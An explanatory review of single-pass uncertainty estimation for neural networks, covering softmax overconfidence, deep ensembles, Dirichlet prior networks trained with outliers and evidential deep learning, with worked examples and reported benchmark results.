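# Single-pass uncertainty estimation in neural networks: evidential, prior-network and distance-aware methods

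## What single-pass uncertainty methods try to do

Single-pass uncertainty methods estimate how far to trust each prediction of a neural network, using one trained network and running it once per input. Researchers judge these methods against the deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the networks disagree, the training data are not enough to determine the answer. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as one network, both to train and to run. Since 2018 researchers have proposed a series of methods that try to get the same information from a single network.

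### Confidence far from the training data

A network that sorts inputs into K classes first computes K numbers, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability usually serves as the network's confidence. Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities fit the training labels, but it does not directly constrain the probabilities for kinds of input absent from the training data.

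Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes increasingly confident as almost any input is scaled up, even far from the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, an input multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters one region and stays there. Each logit then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and all the others widens without limit, and the softmax confidence tends to 100%. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits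 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only delays the effect.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Experiments on images show a milder effect. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from the same set, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. With ten classes and no relevant knowledge, 10% would be appropriate. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, so it carries some information, but it should have fallen much further.

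### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 50% for each of two classes can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data cannot remove it. For example, the best available model of a coin toss gives heads and tails 50% each, and further tosses will not improve on that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as knowledge grows. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give 50% to each answer when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question.

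The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. Researchers working on neural networks mostly hold the inputs and classes fixed and ask only whether more training examples would reduce the uncertainty.

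The source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can abstain, hand the case to a person or request more data, though it may not matter much if the system must always answer. These options interested researchers concerned with safety. Hein and colleagues had in mind a self-driving car that falls back on other sensors, or a diagnostic system that calls in a doctor, when an input lies far from anything in training. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, argue that a high uncertainty score gives a human the chance to step in, whereas a wrong answer with 95% confidence may go unquestioned.

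### What an ensemble measures

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the deep ensemble in its current form. The method trains M networks on the whole training set, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples, then averages their M probability vectors. The paper recommends M = 5. Training each network on a different random sample of the data, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, gave worse results in the paper's experiments.

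The usual way to split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts uses entropy. The entropy of a probability vector p is H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Write p_m for the output of network m and p̄ for the average over the M networks. Then

H(p̄) = I + (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

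The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, represents the epistemic part and is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

For example, two ensembles of two networks each might classify an input into one of two classes. In ensemble A, both networks output (0.5, 0.5). In ensemble B, one outputs (0.95, 0.05) and the other (0.05, 0.95). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both ensembles, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats in both. Each network in A has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the mutual information is zero because the two predictions are identical. Each network in B has an entropy of only 0.199 nats, and the mutual information is 0.495 nats because the two predictions are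 confident but contradictory. If a single softmax network outputs (0.5, 0.5), there is no way to tell from that output which of these situations holds.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used a toy problem and an ensemble of five networks to demonstrate the difference between uncertainty from overlapping classes and uncertainty from missing training data. Every network had high entropy where the classes overlapped. In a region without training data, entropy was low in some networks and high in others. The ensemble's mutual information was high only in that region.

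Gillis and Trappenberg report that Wimmer and colleagues objected to the decomposition in 2023 because mutual information can stay low even when ensemble members disagree, if each member's prediction is uncertain. For example, two networks with the outputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.020. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the decomposition as a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Most single-pass methods nevertheless adopted it.

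The same survey calls ensembles the "de facto gold standard", citing several independent benchmarks. It also notes that correcting the confidence of the individual members first narrows the ensembles' lead, and that less demanding methods recover much of the benefit. An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, M forward passes for every prediction and M sets of weights in memory. Mukhoti and colleagues say this burden is why ensembles have been slow to reach real-life and mobile applications.

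### One output in place of many

With three classes, each probability vector corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one class, and the centre represents equal probabilities. For a given input, an ensemble of five networks produces five points in this triangle. A second-order distribution instead places a continuous density over the triangle, and a network that could output this density directly would need only one forward pass.

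The standard choice of distribution over class probabilities is the Dirichlet. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes it in detail. It has one positive concentration parameter α_k per class, and its density at a probability vector π is proportional to the product of the terms π_k^(α_k − 1). The mean prediction for class k is α_k / S, where S, the precision, is the sum of all the concentration parameters. For a given mean, a larger S gives a tighter density. An ordinary classifier can produce a Dirichlet distribution with almost no change, by applying the exponential function to its K logits and using the results as α_1 to α_K.

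The parameters can also be read as counts. If we start from a Dirichlet with parameters α_k and observe N_k examples of each class k, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet with parameters α_k + N_k. For example, 99 observations of each class turn Dir(1, 1, 1), which is flat over the triangle, into Dir(100, 100, 100). The increase over the starting value is called evidence. It is also called a pseudo-count, because a neural network outputs it without counting examples.

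For a Dirichlet, both parts of the entropy decomposition have exact formulas:

mean entropy = Σ_k (α_k / S) [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)]

I = Σ_k (α_k / S) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1) − ln(α_k / S)]

ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers, differences of ψ reduce to sums of fractions. The mean entropy for Dir(1, 1, 1) is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. The average prediction is one third for each class, so the total uncertainty is ln 3 = 1.099, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.265. The same calculation for sharper distributions with the same mean gives the following values in nats.

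| Distribution | S | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| Dir(10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1.099 | 1.066 | 0.033 |
| Dir(100, 100, 100) | 300 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |

All three rows yield the same class probabilities. Dir(100, 100, 100) corresponds to ensemble A, with firm agreement that the input is ambiguous, while Dir(1, 1, 1) makes every probability vector equally plausible. When all the α_k are large, I is roughly (K − 1) / (2S) whatever the mean prediction, so epistemic uncertainty in a Dirichlet network depends largely on S.

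Ulmer and colleagues illustrate this hope with the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower. For a test point in an empty area, roughly equidistant from the three species, an ensemble of 50 networks still favoured two of them, while a Dirichlet network gave an almost flat density. This is only one point in a toy dataset, and their survey warns that ordinary training does not encourage this behaviour. In an ensemble, the spread comes from actual differences between separately trained networks, whereas in a Dirichlet network, S depends on what the loss function rewards.

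### How researchers test an uncertainty estimate

There is no known correct value for the epistemic uncertainty of an input, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted, so researchers test estimates of it indirectly.

The most common test is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The researcher mixes test images from the training source with images from elsewhere and checks whether the latter receive higher uncertainty scores. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; 50% is chance. The softmax confidence of the CIFAR-10 network described above reaches an AUROC of 85% against images of house numbers. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. A good AUROC shows that the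 score tends to rank OOD images above normal ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure their size or show whether they would fall if similar images were added to the training set. Standard image collections also contain few ambiguous pictures, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, so the test can fail to reveal that a score confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If 80 of 100 predictions made at 90% confidence are correct, that bin has a gap of 10 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins. More importantly, ECE evaluates the averaged prediction,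 not its epistemic part. A classifier that ignored its input and always output the overall class frequencies would score almost perfectly. Gillis and Trappenberg add that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour once the data change.

In selective prediction, the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs, and the researcher measures accuracy on the rest as the share of rejected inputs grows. This test comes closest to the practical aim of deferring to a person. Because a model errs on ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, total uncertainty is the natural score for ranking inputs, and Hofman and colleagues follow recent practice in using it. A method can therefore do well on this test without a usable epistemic estimate.

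Active learning starts with a small labelled set. In each round, the model's uncertainty scores determine which inputs to label next, and the model then trains again on the enlarged set. In principle this is the most direct of the standard tests, because epistemic uncertainty is the part that new labels can reduce. But in the experiments of Hofman and colleagues, total uncertainty selected inputs at least as well as epistemic uncertainty did, on both tabular data and CIFAR-10. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10 mainly because they are stronger predictors, and much of their advantage remained when inputs were chosen at random. Without such a random control, an active-learning result is weak evidence about the uncertainty score.

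Epistemic uncertainty should, by definition, shrink as training data grows, so another check is to train on increasingly large portions of the same dataset and see whether the score falls. Mukhoti and colleagues ran this check on handwritten digits.

### Two routes to a single pass

One route is to predict the second-order distribution itself. Two methods for classification appeared in 2018. Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to output a flat Dirichlet on out-of-distribution examples, and introduced the term distributional uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty that arises because an input is unlike the training data. Sensoy and colleagues introduced evidential deep learning, which trains without such examples. In 2020, Amini and colleagues extended evidential learning to regression, where the output is a number rather than a class. The same year, Charpentier and colleagues published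 posterior networks, which derive the pseudo-counts from an estimate of the density of the training data near an input.

The other route measures how far an input lies from the training data and leaves the class probabilities as they are. Besides their negative result, Hein and colleagues proved a positive one that supports this approach. It applies to radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax output is close to uniform. They called a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

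Distance-aware methods measure distance in feature space, the space of vectors that the network passes to its output layer, because distances between raw pixels poorly reflect differences in content. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ, 2020) uses the distance to a central point for each class. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP, 2020) and Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE, 2021) replace the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU, 2021) fits a probability density to the features after ordinary training. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that distance can stand in for epistemic uncertainty because an input far from the training data is no longer far once it is added to that data, so the score falls with new data, as epistemic uncertainty must by definition.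 This argument assumes that the network separates dissimilar inputs in feature space. It fails under feature collapse, when the network gives an unfamiliar input features close to those of familiar ones.

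## Dirichlet prior networks trained on outlier data

A Dirichlet network can flag unfamiliar inputs only if training lowers the precision S on them. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, did this directly by training a network with a sharp Dirichlet as the target for ordinary labelled examples and a flat one for outliers from another source. They called it a prior network because it outputs a prior distribution over class probabilities for each input.

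### Three levels of uncertainty

In the Bayesian view of a neural network, the training data D leave the weights θ uncertain, and the prediction is an average over all plausible weights. An ensemble approximates this average with a handful of networks. Malinin and Gales added a level in between, a distribution over class-probability vectors π:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | π) p(π | x, θ) p(θ | D) dπ dθ

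The factor P(y | π) represents aleatoric uncertainty, also called data uncertainty, p(π | x, θ) represents distributional uncertainty, and p(θ | D) represents model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the weights. Without p(π | x, θ), distributional uncertainty has to appear as disagreement between sets of weights, as it does in an ensemble.

The integral over θ is intractable for a network with millions of weights, so Malinin and Gales replaced p(θ | D) with a single trained set of weights, which removes model uncertainty from the calculation. For simplicity, they assumed that one set would suffice given enough data and suitable regularization. Ulmer and colleagues note that such a network can no longer estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of plausible weights and must use the shape of its Dirichlet instead.

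### Why cross-entropy leaves the precision undetermined

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. In a Dirichlet network that uses exponentiated logits as concentrations, this probability is the softmax output. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies all the concentrations by the same factor but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

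For example, the logits (2, 0, 0) give the concentrations (7.4, 1, 1), so S is 9.4 and the first class has a probability of 79%. The logits (5, 3, 3) give (148, 20, 20), so S is 189, but the probability is still 79% and the cross-entropy is the same. After ordinary training, S is therefore a by-product of the starting weights and the optimizer, and a loss meant to control S has to depend on it explicitly.

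### Training with two targets

Prior-network training sets a target Dirichlet for every input. For a labelled training input, the target is sharp and concentrated near the corner for the correct class. The researcher chooses its precision by hand, and Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. Putting all the weight on one class would require concentrations of zero for the others, which a Dirichlet does not allow, so they moved a small amount of probability to the wrong classes. Their later papers use a simpler rule that sets the concentration to β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class. With β = 100 and three classes, the target is Dir(101, 1, 1) when the first class is correct. For an outlier, the target is the flat Dir(1, 1, 1).

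The loss measures the gap between target and output with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, where the average runs over the first of them. Between a target with concentrations β_k and an output with concentrations α_k, it has an exact formula:

KL(target ‖ output) = ln Γ(S_β) − ln Γ(S_α) + Σ_k [ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(β_k)] + Σ_k (β_k − α_k) [ψ(β_k) − ψ(S_β)]

S_β and S_α are the two precisions and Γ is the gamma function. The full loss has one term for each kind of input:

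L = average over training inputs of KL(sharp target ‖ output) + γ · average over outliers of KL(flat target ‖ output)

The later version introduced the weight γ; the original loss counted both terms equally. Malinin and Gales also added ordinary cross-entropy on the training inputs for CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN.

With three classes, the output should behave as follows on the triangle of probability vectors:

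- For a clear training-like input, the density sits tightly in one corner, as in Dir(101, 1, 1).
- For an ambiguous but familiar input, it sits tightly in the middle, as in Dir(34, 34, 34).
- For an input similar to the outliers, it spreads evenly over the triangle.
- For an input unlike both the training data and the outliers, neither term of the loss applies. The output depends on how the network happens to generalize, and it can be a sharp density in a corner.

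Each training label names one class, so every sharp target in the loss sits in a corner of the simplex, and no target has the shape wanted for ambiguous inputs. A density in the middle can arise only as a compromise between conflicting labels, and the original loss produces the wrong compromise.

### Overlapping classes and the direction of the KL divergence

In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) traced this problem to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The original loss uses the forward KL, with the target first. When inputs that look alike have different labels, minimizing the average forward KL is equivalent to fitting one Dirichlet to a mixture of the corner targets, which has a peak in each corner. The forward KL heavily penalizes an output with almost no density where the target has some, so the fitted Dirichlet has to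 place density at every peak.

A two-class example makes the effect concrete. Suppose that 60% of the inputs of a certain appearance belong to class A and 40% to class B, with β = 100. The targets are Dir(101, 1) for A and Dir(1, 101) for B. The best fit under the forward KL matches the average logarithm of each probability under the mixture:

ψ(α_A) − ψ(S) = 0.6 · (−0.010) + 0.4 · (−5.197) = −2.085

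ψ(α_B) − ψ(S) = 0.6 · (−5.197) + 0.4 · (−0.010) = −3.122

The numerical solution is roughly Dir(0.24, 0.19). Both concentrations are below 1, so the density lies mostly at the two ends, with very little in the middle, where it should be for an ambiguous input.

The reverse KL puts the output first. Averaging it over the labels averages the logarithms of the target densities, which amounts to multiplying the densities, each raised to the power of its label frequency. A product of Dirichlet densities is again proportional to a Dirichlet density, and its concentrations are the weighted average of the target concentrations:

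0.6 · (101, 1) + 0.4 · (1, 101) = (61, 41)

Dir(61, 41) has a single peak, at 60% for class A. The table compares both solutions with the flat target for outliers. It includes differential entropy, which measures how evenly a density spreads and is highest for the flat Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales used it alongside mutual information as an uncertainty score.

| Output | S | Probability of A | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
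|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Dir(0.24, 0.19) | 0.43 | 55% | 0.450 | −1.93 |
| Reverse KL, Dir(61, 41) | 102 | 60% | 0.005 | −1.61 |
| Outlier target, Dir(1, 1) | 2 | 50% | 0.193 | 0 |

Under the forward KL, a familiar but ambiguous input has more than twice the mutual information of an outlier, so mutual information ranks the two in the wrong order. The predicted probability is also inaccurate. Differential entropy still ranks them correctly, because the ambiguous input's density is concentrated at the ends and is far from flat.

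Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern in an artificial dataset with three heavily overlapping classes and a thin shell of outliers around them. With the forward KL, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the data. With the reverse KL, it was low throughout the data and high outside it. They stress that the forward KL still suits cases where the correct second-order distribution, or samples from it, is available for each input, such as when the teacher is an ensemble.

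### What the experiments found

The 2018 experiments compared a prior network with a plain softmax network and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and treats the runs as an ensemble. For the digit set MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated outliers from a simple statistical model of the digits, increasing its variance so that samples fell near the edge of the data. For CIFAR-10, they took outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs whose 100 classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

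On MNIST, all three methods detected characters from other alphabets almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the prior network's AUROC was 98.5% against SVHN, 94.6% against LSUN (photographs of scenes) and 94.6% against TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The best baseline scores were 90.8%, 91.4% and 89.2%. The three methods were almost equal at detecting the network's own mistakes on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.2% for the prior network and 92.4% and 92.5% for the baselines.

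Neither baseline was trained on outliers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the Dirichlet from that of the additional images. The other scores suggest that the gain came mainly from the images. The entropy of the prior network's average prediction, which any softmax network can provide, reached 98.2%, 94.4% and 94.3% on the same three tests, almost as high as differential entropy. Malinin and Gales attribute the small difference to the data, since the classes in CIFAR-10 rarely overlap.

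They therefore repeated the MNIST test with strong noise added to the images, which makes many digits ambiguous. The softmax network's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, and that of Monte Carlo dropout, scored by mutual information, fell from 99.3% to 79.1%. The prior network stayed at 99.8% when scored by differential entropy. This is the best evidence in the paper that a Dirichlet output can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. But when scored by mutual information, the same network reached only 22.3%, far below chance, which means it usually gave ambiguous digits higher values than unfamiliar characters. The 60/40 example shows the same disagreement between the two scores.

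The 2019 experiments added a deep ensemble of five networks and dropped the auxiliary cross-entropy term. Without that term, training with the forward KL made classification worse. The forward-KL network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for a plain network, 7.5% for the reverse-KL network and 6.6% for the ensemble. Malinin and Gales report no forward-KL result on CIFAR-100. The reverse-KL network's error rate there was 28.1%, between the plain network's 30.4% and the ensemble's 26.9%. The OOD results, in AUROC with mutual information as the score, were as follows.

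| Training set | Outlier set | OOD test set | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 89.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 93.2% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.3% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 78.9% | – | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 85.6% | – | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | – | 57.8% |

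The prior network trained with the reverse KL loss beat the ensemble in five of the six tests, though it again had the advantage of extra outlier images. In the sixth, it was barely better than chance and almost 19 points behind the ensemble. Malinin and Gales attribute this result to the classifier not having learned CIFAR-100 well enough and to the choice of outliers, rather than to the loss. If they are right, the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on which outliers the researcher chooses for training, before knowing what unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

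### Adversarial inputs as outliers

An adversarial attack alters an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to change a network's prediction. Such images are hard for a prior network to detect because they don't resemble the photographs in an ordinary outlier set. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) measured the joint success rate, which is how often an attack both changed the prediction and escaped detection. When a CIFAR-10 prior network was trained with only CIFAR-100 as outliers, strong multi-step attacks reached a joint success rate of 80%, compared with over 90% for a softmax network and for Monte Carlo dropout. When training also included images altered by a simple one-step attack, the peak rate fell to 15%. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Attacks that were designed to evade it produced the intended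 wrong class in almost 100% of cases on the softmax network and in 40% to 45% on the prior networks.

In the 2019 version, the altered images replaced the ordinary outliers. The network was trained to predict a wide Dirichlet for them, with a concentration of 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, so that it would classify them correctly and report high uncertainty. The attackers had full knowledge of the network and its detector and could shift each pixel by up to 30 brightness levels out of about 255. After 1,000 steps of optimization on CIFAR-10, the joint success rate was 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5, the maximum under this version of the measure, against the other defences. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales tested only attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and left two strong attacks of other kinds for later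 work.

According to Ulmer and colleagues, an independent 2021 study by Kopetzki and colleagues found that adversarial changes to the input degraded OOD detection across a family of Dirichlet networks, including prior networks trained with outliers.

### Endless unfamiliar inputs, a finite outlier set

The main objection to prior networks is that an input can be unfamiliar in infinitely many ways, and any outlier set covers only some of them. Ulmer and colleagues add that suitable outliers are often unavailable. The experiments support the main objection. The CIFAR-100 network separated LSUN perfectly but barely separated CIFAR-10, and the defence against attacks improved sharply only once training included attacked images. In both cases, the network's S appears to have reflected similarity to the chosen outliers more than unfamiliarity in general.

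Researchers can also generate outliers instead of collecting them, which removes the need for a second dataset. Ideally, these outliers lie close to the edge of the training data, where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar matters most. Malinin and Gales generated outliers for MNIST but left more complex images to others. Ulmer and colleagues list later attempts: Chen and colleagues (2018) used adversarial changes to training images, Sensoy and colleagues (2020) used a variational autoencoder, and Hu and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network. The last two methods use models that learn to produce new images. Ulmer and colleagues say artificial outliers have the same weakness as collected ones, since a generator also covers only part of the space.

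*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) addresses a different weakness, which is that the outputs for ambiguous inputs resemble those for outliers. Even under the reverse KL, the evidence for an ambiguous input is divided among several classes, which makes the Dirichlet more diffuse. In the paper's three-class example, Dir(34, 34, 34) has a mutual information of 0.0097, compared with 0.0008 for a density in one corner with the same S of 102. With 100 classes, the values are 0.23 and 0.02. A flat Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.265 with three classes and 0.42 with 100, so the overlap grows from a minor problem to a serious one as the number of classes increases.

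They solve this by making the output for outliers more extreme than a flat Dirichlet. The network learns logits of around −5 for outliers, which puts every concentration near 0.007 and concentrates the density at all the corners of the simplex. With three classes, mutual information rises to 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The forward KL wrongly gave this shape to ambiguous inputs, but here it is reserved for unfamiliar ones. Lowering the outlier target below 1 in the reverse-KL loss would not work, because the concentrations could then take uncontrolled values. Nandy and colleagues instead trained the class probabilities with cross-entropy and controlled the precision with a separate term, the average of a sigmoid function of the logits. The sigmoid levels off for large positive and negative logits, so this term has almost no effect on the logits once they are far enough from zero. They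 report better OOD detection than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Their network still trains on an outlier set, so the wider gap between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs helps only with inputs that the network treats like those outliers.

Malinin and Gales used variants of a single convolutional design, VGG, in all their image experiments, so their results provide no evidence about other architectures. Ulmer and colleagues conclude from their survey that Dirichlet networks need careful design of both the architecture and the loss to behave as intended on unfamiliar inputs.

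Using a second real dataset nevertheless became standard for training prior networks, according to *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023). The paper treats this explicit outlier set as the main difference from evidential deep learning.

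## Evidential deep learning for classification

Evidential deep learning trains a Dirichlet network on ordinary labelled examples, without the outlier set that prior networks need. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) designed the network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and close to none for an input it cannot classify. Since training includes no unfamiliar inputs, low total evidence on them can only come from how the network happens to generalize.

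### Subjective logic and vacuity

Evidential deep learning is based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which generalizes Bayesian probability by letting people assign belief to a set of possible answers without dividing it among them. Someone with no idea which of three classes is correct can put all their belief on the whole set. Subjective logic expresses such assignments, called opinions, as Dirichlet distributions. With K classes, an opinion has a belief mass b_k for each class and a mass u for the whole set, and these masses sum to 1. Sensoy and colleagues call u the uncertainty, and later papers call it vacuity.

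To produce an opinion, the network replaces softmax with a function that cannot give negative values. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU. The K outputs are the evidence e_k, and the other quantities follow from them:

α_k = e_k + 1,  S = Σ_k α_k,  b_k = e_k / S,  u = K / S

For example, suppose a three-class network outputs the evidence (8, 1, 0). The concentrations are (9, 2, 1) and S is 12. The belief masses are 0.667, 0.083 and 0, which leaves a vacuity of 0.25. The predicted probabilities α_k / S are 0.75, 0.167 and 0.083, and each equals the belief mass for that class plus a third of the vacuity. With no evidence, the Dirichlet is flat and the vacuity is 1. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the same nine units of evidence would give a vacuity of 0.92.

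### Error plus variance

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy, ln S − ln α_y for the correct class y, which is 0.288 in the example if class 1 is correct. The second averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet, which gives ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), or 0.302. The third averages the squared error over the Dirichlet. They preferred the third because the other two produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results in their experiments. They left explaining these results to later work.

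To derive the squared-error loss, write y_k for the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p̂_k for the mean prediction α_k / S. The expected value of (y_k − π_k)² is y_k² − 2y_k p̂_k + E[π_k²]. Since E[π_k²] is p̂_k² plus the variance of π_k, and that variance is p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1) for a Dirichlet, the loss separates into an error and a variance:

L = Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)

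In the example, the error is 0.25² + 0.167² + 0.083² = 0.097. The variance is 0.403 / 13 = 0.031, so the loss is 0.128.

Adding evidence for the correct class reduces the error, and so does removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most. However, for fixed class probabilities, increasing S also always reduces the loss, even when the input is ambiguous. For example, Dir(90, 20, 10) gives the same class probabilities as Dir(9, 2, 1) and therefore the same error, but its variance is only 0.003. Sensoy and colleagues recognized that a network could fit the data well with arbitrarily large evidence for every class, as long as the correct class had the most.

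### The penalty on misleading evidence

They therefore added a penalty for evidence that supports the wrong classes:

λ_t · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here α̃ is the network's output with the concentration of the correct class reset to 1. The output Dir(9, 2, 1) becomes Dir(1, 2, 1), whose KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet is 0.265. The single unit of evidence for class 2 therefore adds a penalty larger than the squared-error loss.

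The reset keeps the penalty from applying to correct evidence. If the network had output the evidence (8, 0, 0), α̃ would be flat and the penalty would be zero. Without the reset, the penalty would be 2.12, although this is the right output for a clear example of class 1. When the network cannot classify an example correctly, the loss is lowest if it removes its evidence, which moves the output towards the flat Dirichlet.

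The weight λ_t is min(1, t/10), where t is the current epoch, or pass through the training data. A full penalty from the start could push misclassified examples to the flat Dirichlet before the network had time to learn them.

### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested their method on LeNet, a small convolutional network. The evidential version reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.4% for a softmax network and 99.3% for a deep ensemble. On five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for the softmax network, 79% for the deep ensemble and 84% for Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy rose as they rejected predictions with high vacuity.

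To test OOD detection, they ran the MNIST network on images of letters and the CIFAR-10 network on the five classes left out of training. The evidential network's average predictions had higher entropy than those of any baseline, including the ensemble. They reported these results only as curves of the entropy on OOD images, without AUROC. A network that was unsure about every input would also do well on these curves, so they don't show how well the method separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

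Sensoy and colleagues also rotated a handwritten 1. The softmax network classified it with high confidence as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Under a one-step adversarial attack on MNIST, dropout had the highest accuracy but its wrong predictions still had high confidence, while the evidential network's wrong predictions had high entropy. The researchers left the ensemble out of this test because its training had included adversarial images.

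### Examples without evidence give no gradient

Evidential training can fail on harder datasets. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, which extends a 2023 conference paper, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) report that a network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network. They attribute the gap to training examples for which the network outputs no evidence.

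Gradient descent adjusts the weights through the logits o_k, and the gradient for each logit is a product:

∂L/∂o_k = (∂L/∂e_k) · (∂e_k/∂o_k)

The second factor is the slope of the function that turns logits into evidence. For ReLU, this slope is zero whenever the logit is negative. If all K logits are negative, the example has no effect on the weights, whatever its label. A softmax network does not have this problem, because its gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, which is close to −1 for the correct class when the network is badly wrong.

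Two smoother functions, softplus, log(1 + exp(o)), and the exponential, never have a slope of exactly zero, but their slopes are only about 0.05 at a logit of −3 and about 0.00005 at −10, so learning becomes very slow. The KL penalty cannot help, because its gradient passes through the same slope. It can make the problem worse by removing evidence from misclassified examples until they have none.

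Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the fault by training on four MNIST images. A softmax network learned all four. An evidential network with ReLU and no KL penalty learned only two, and its evidence for the other two fell to zero and stayed there, so its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations.

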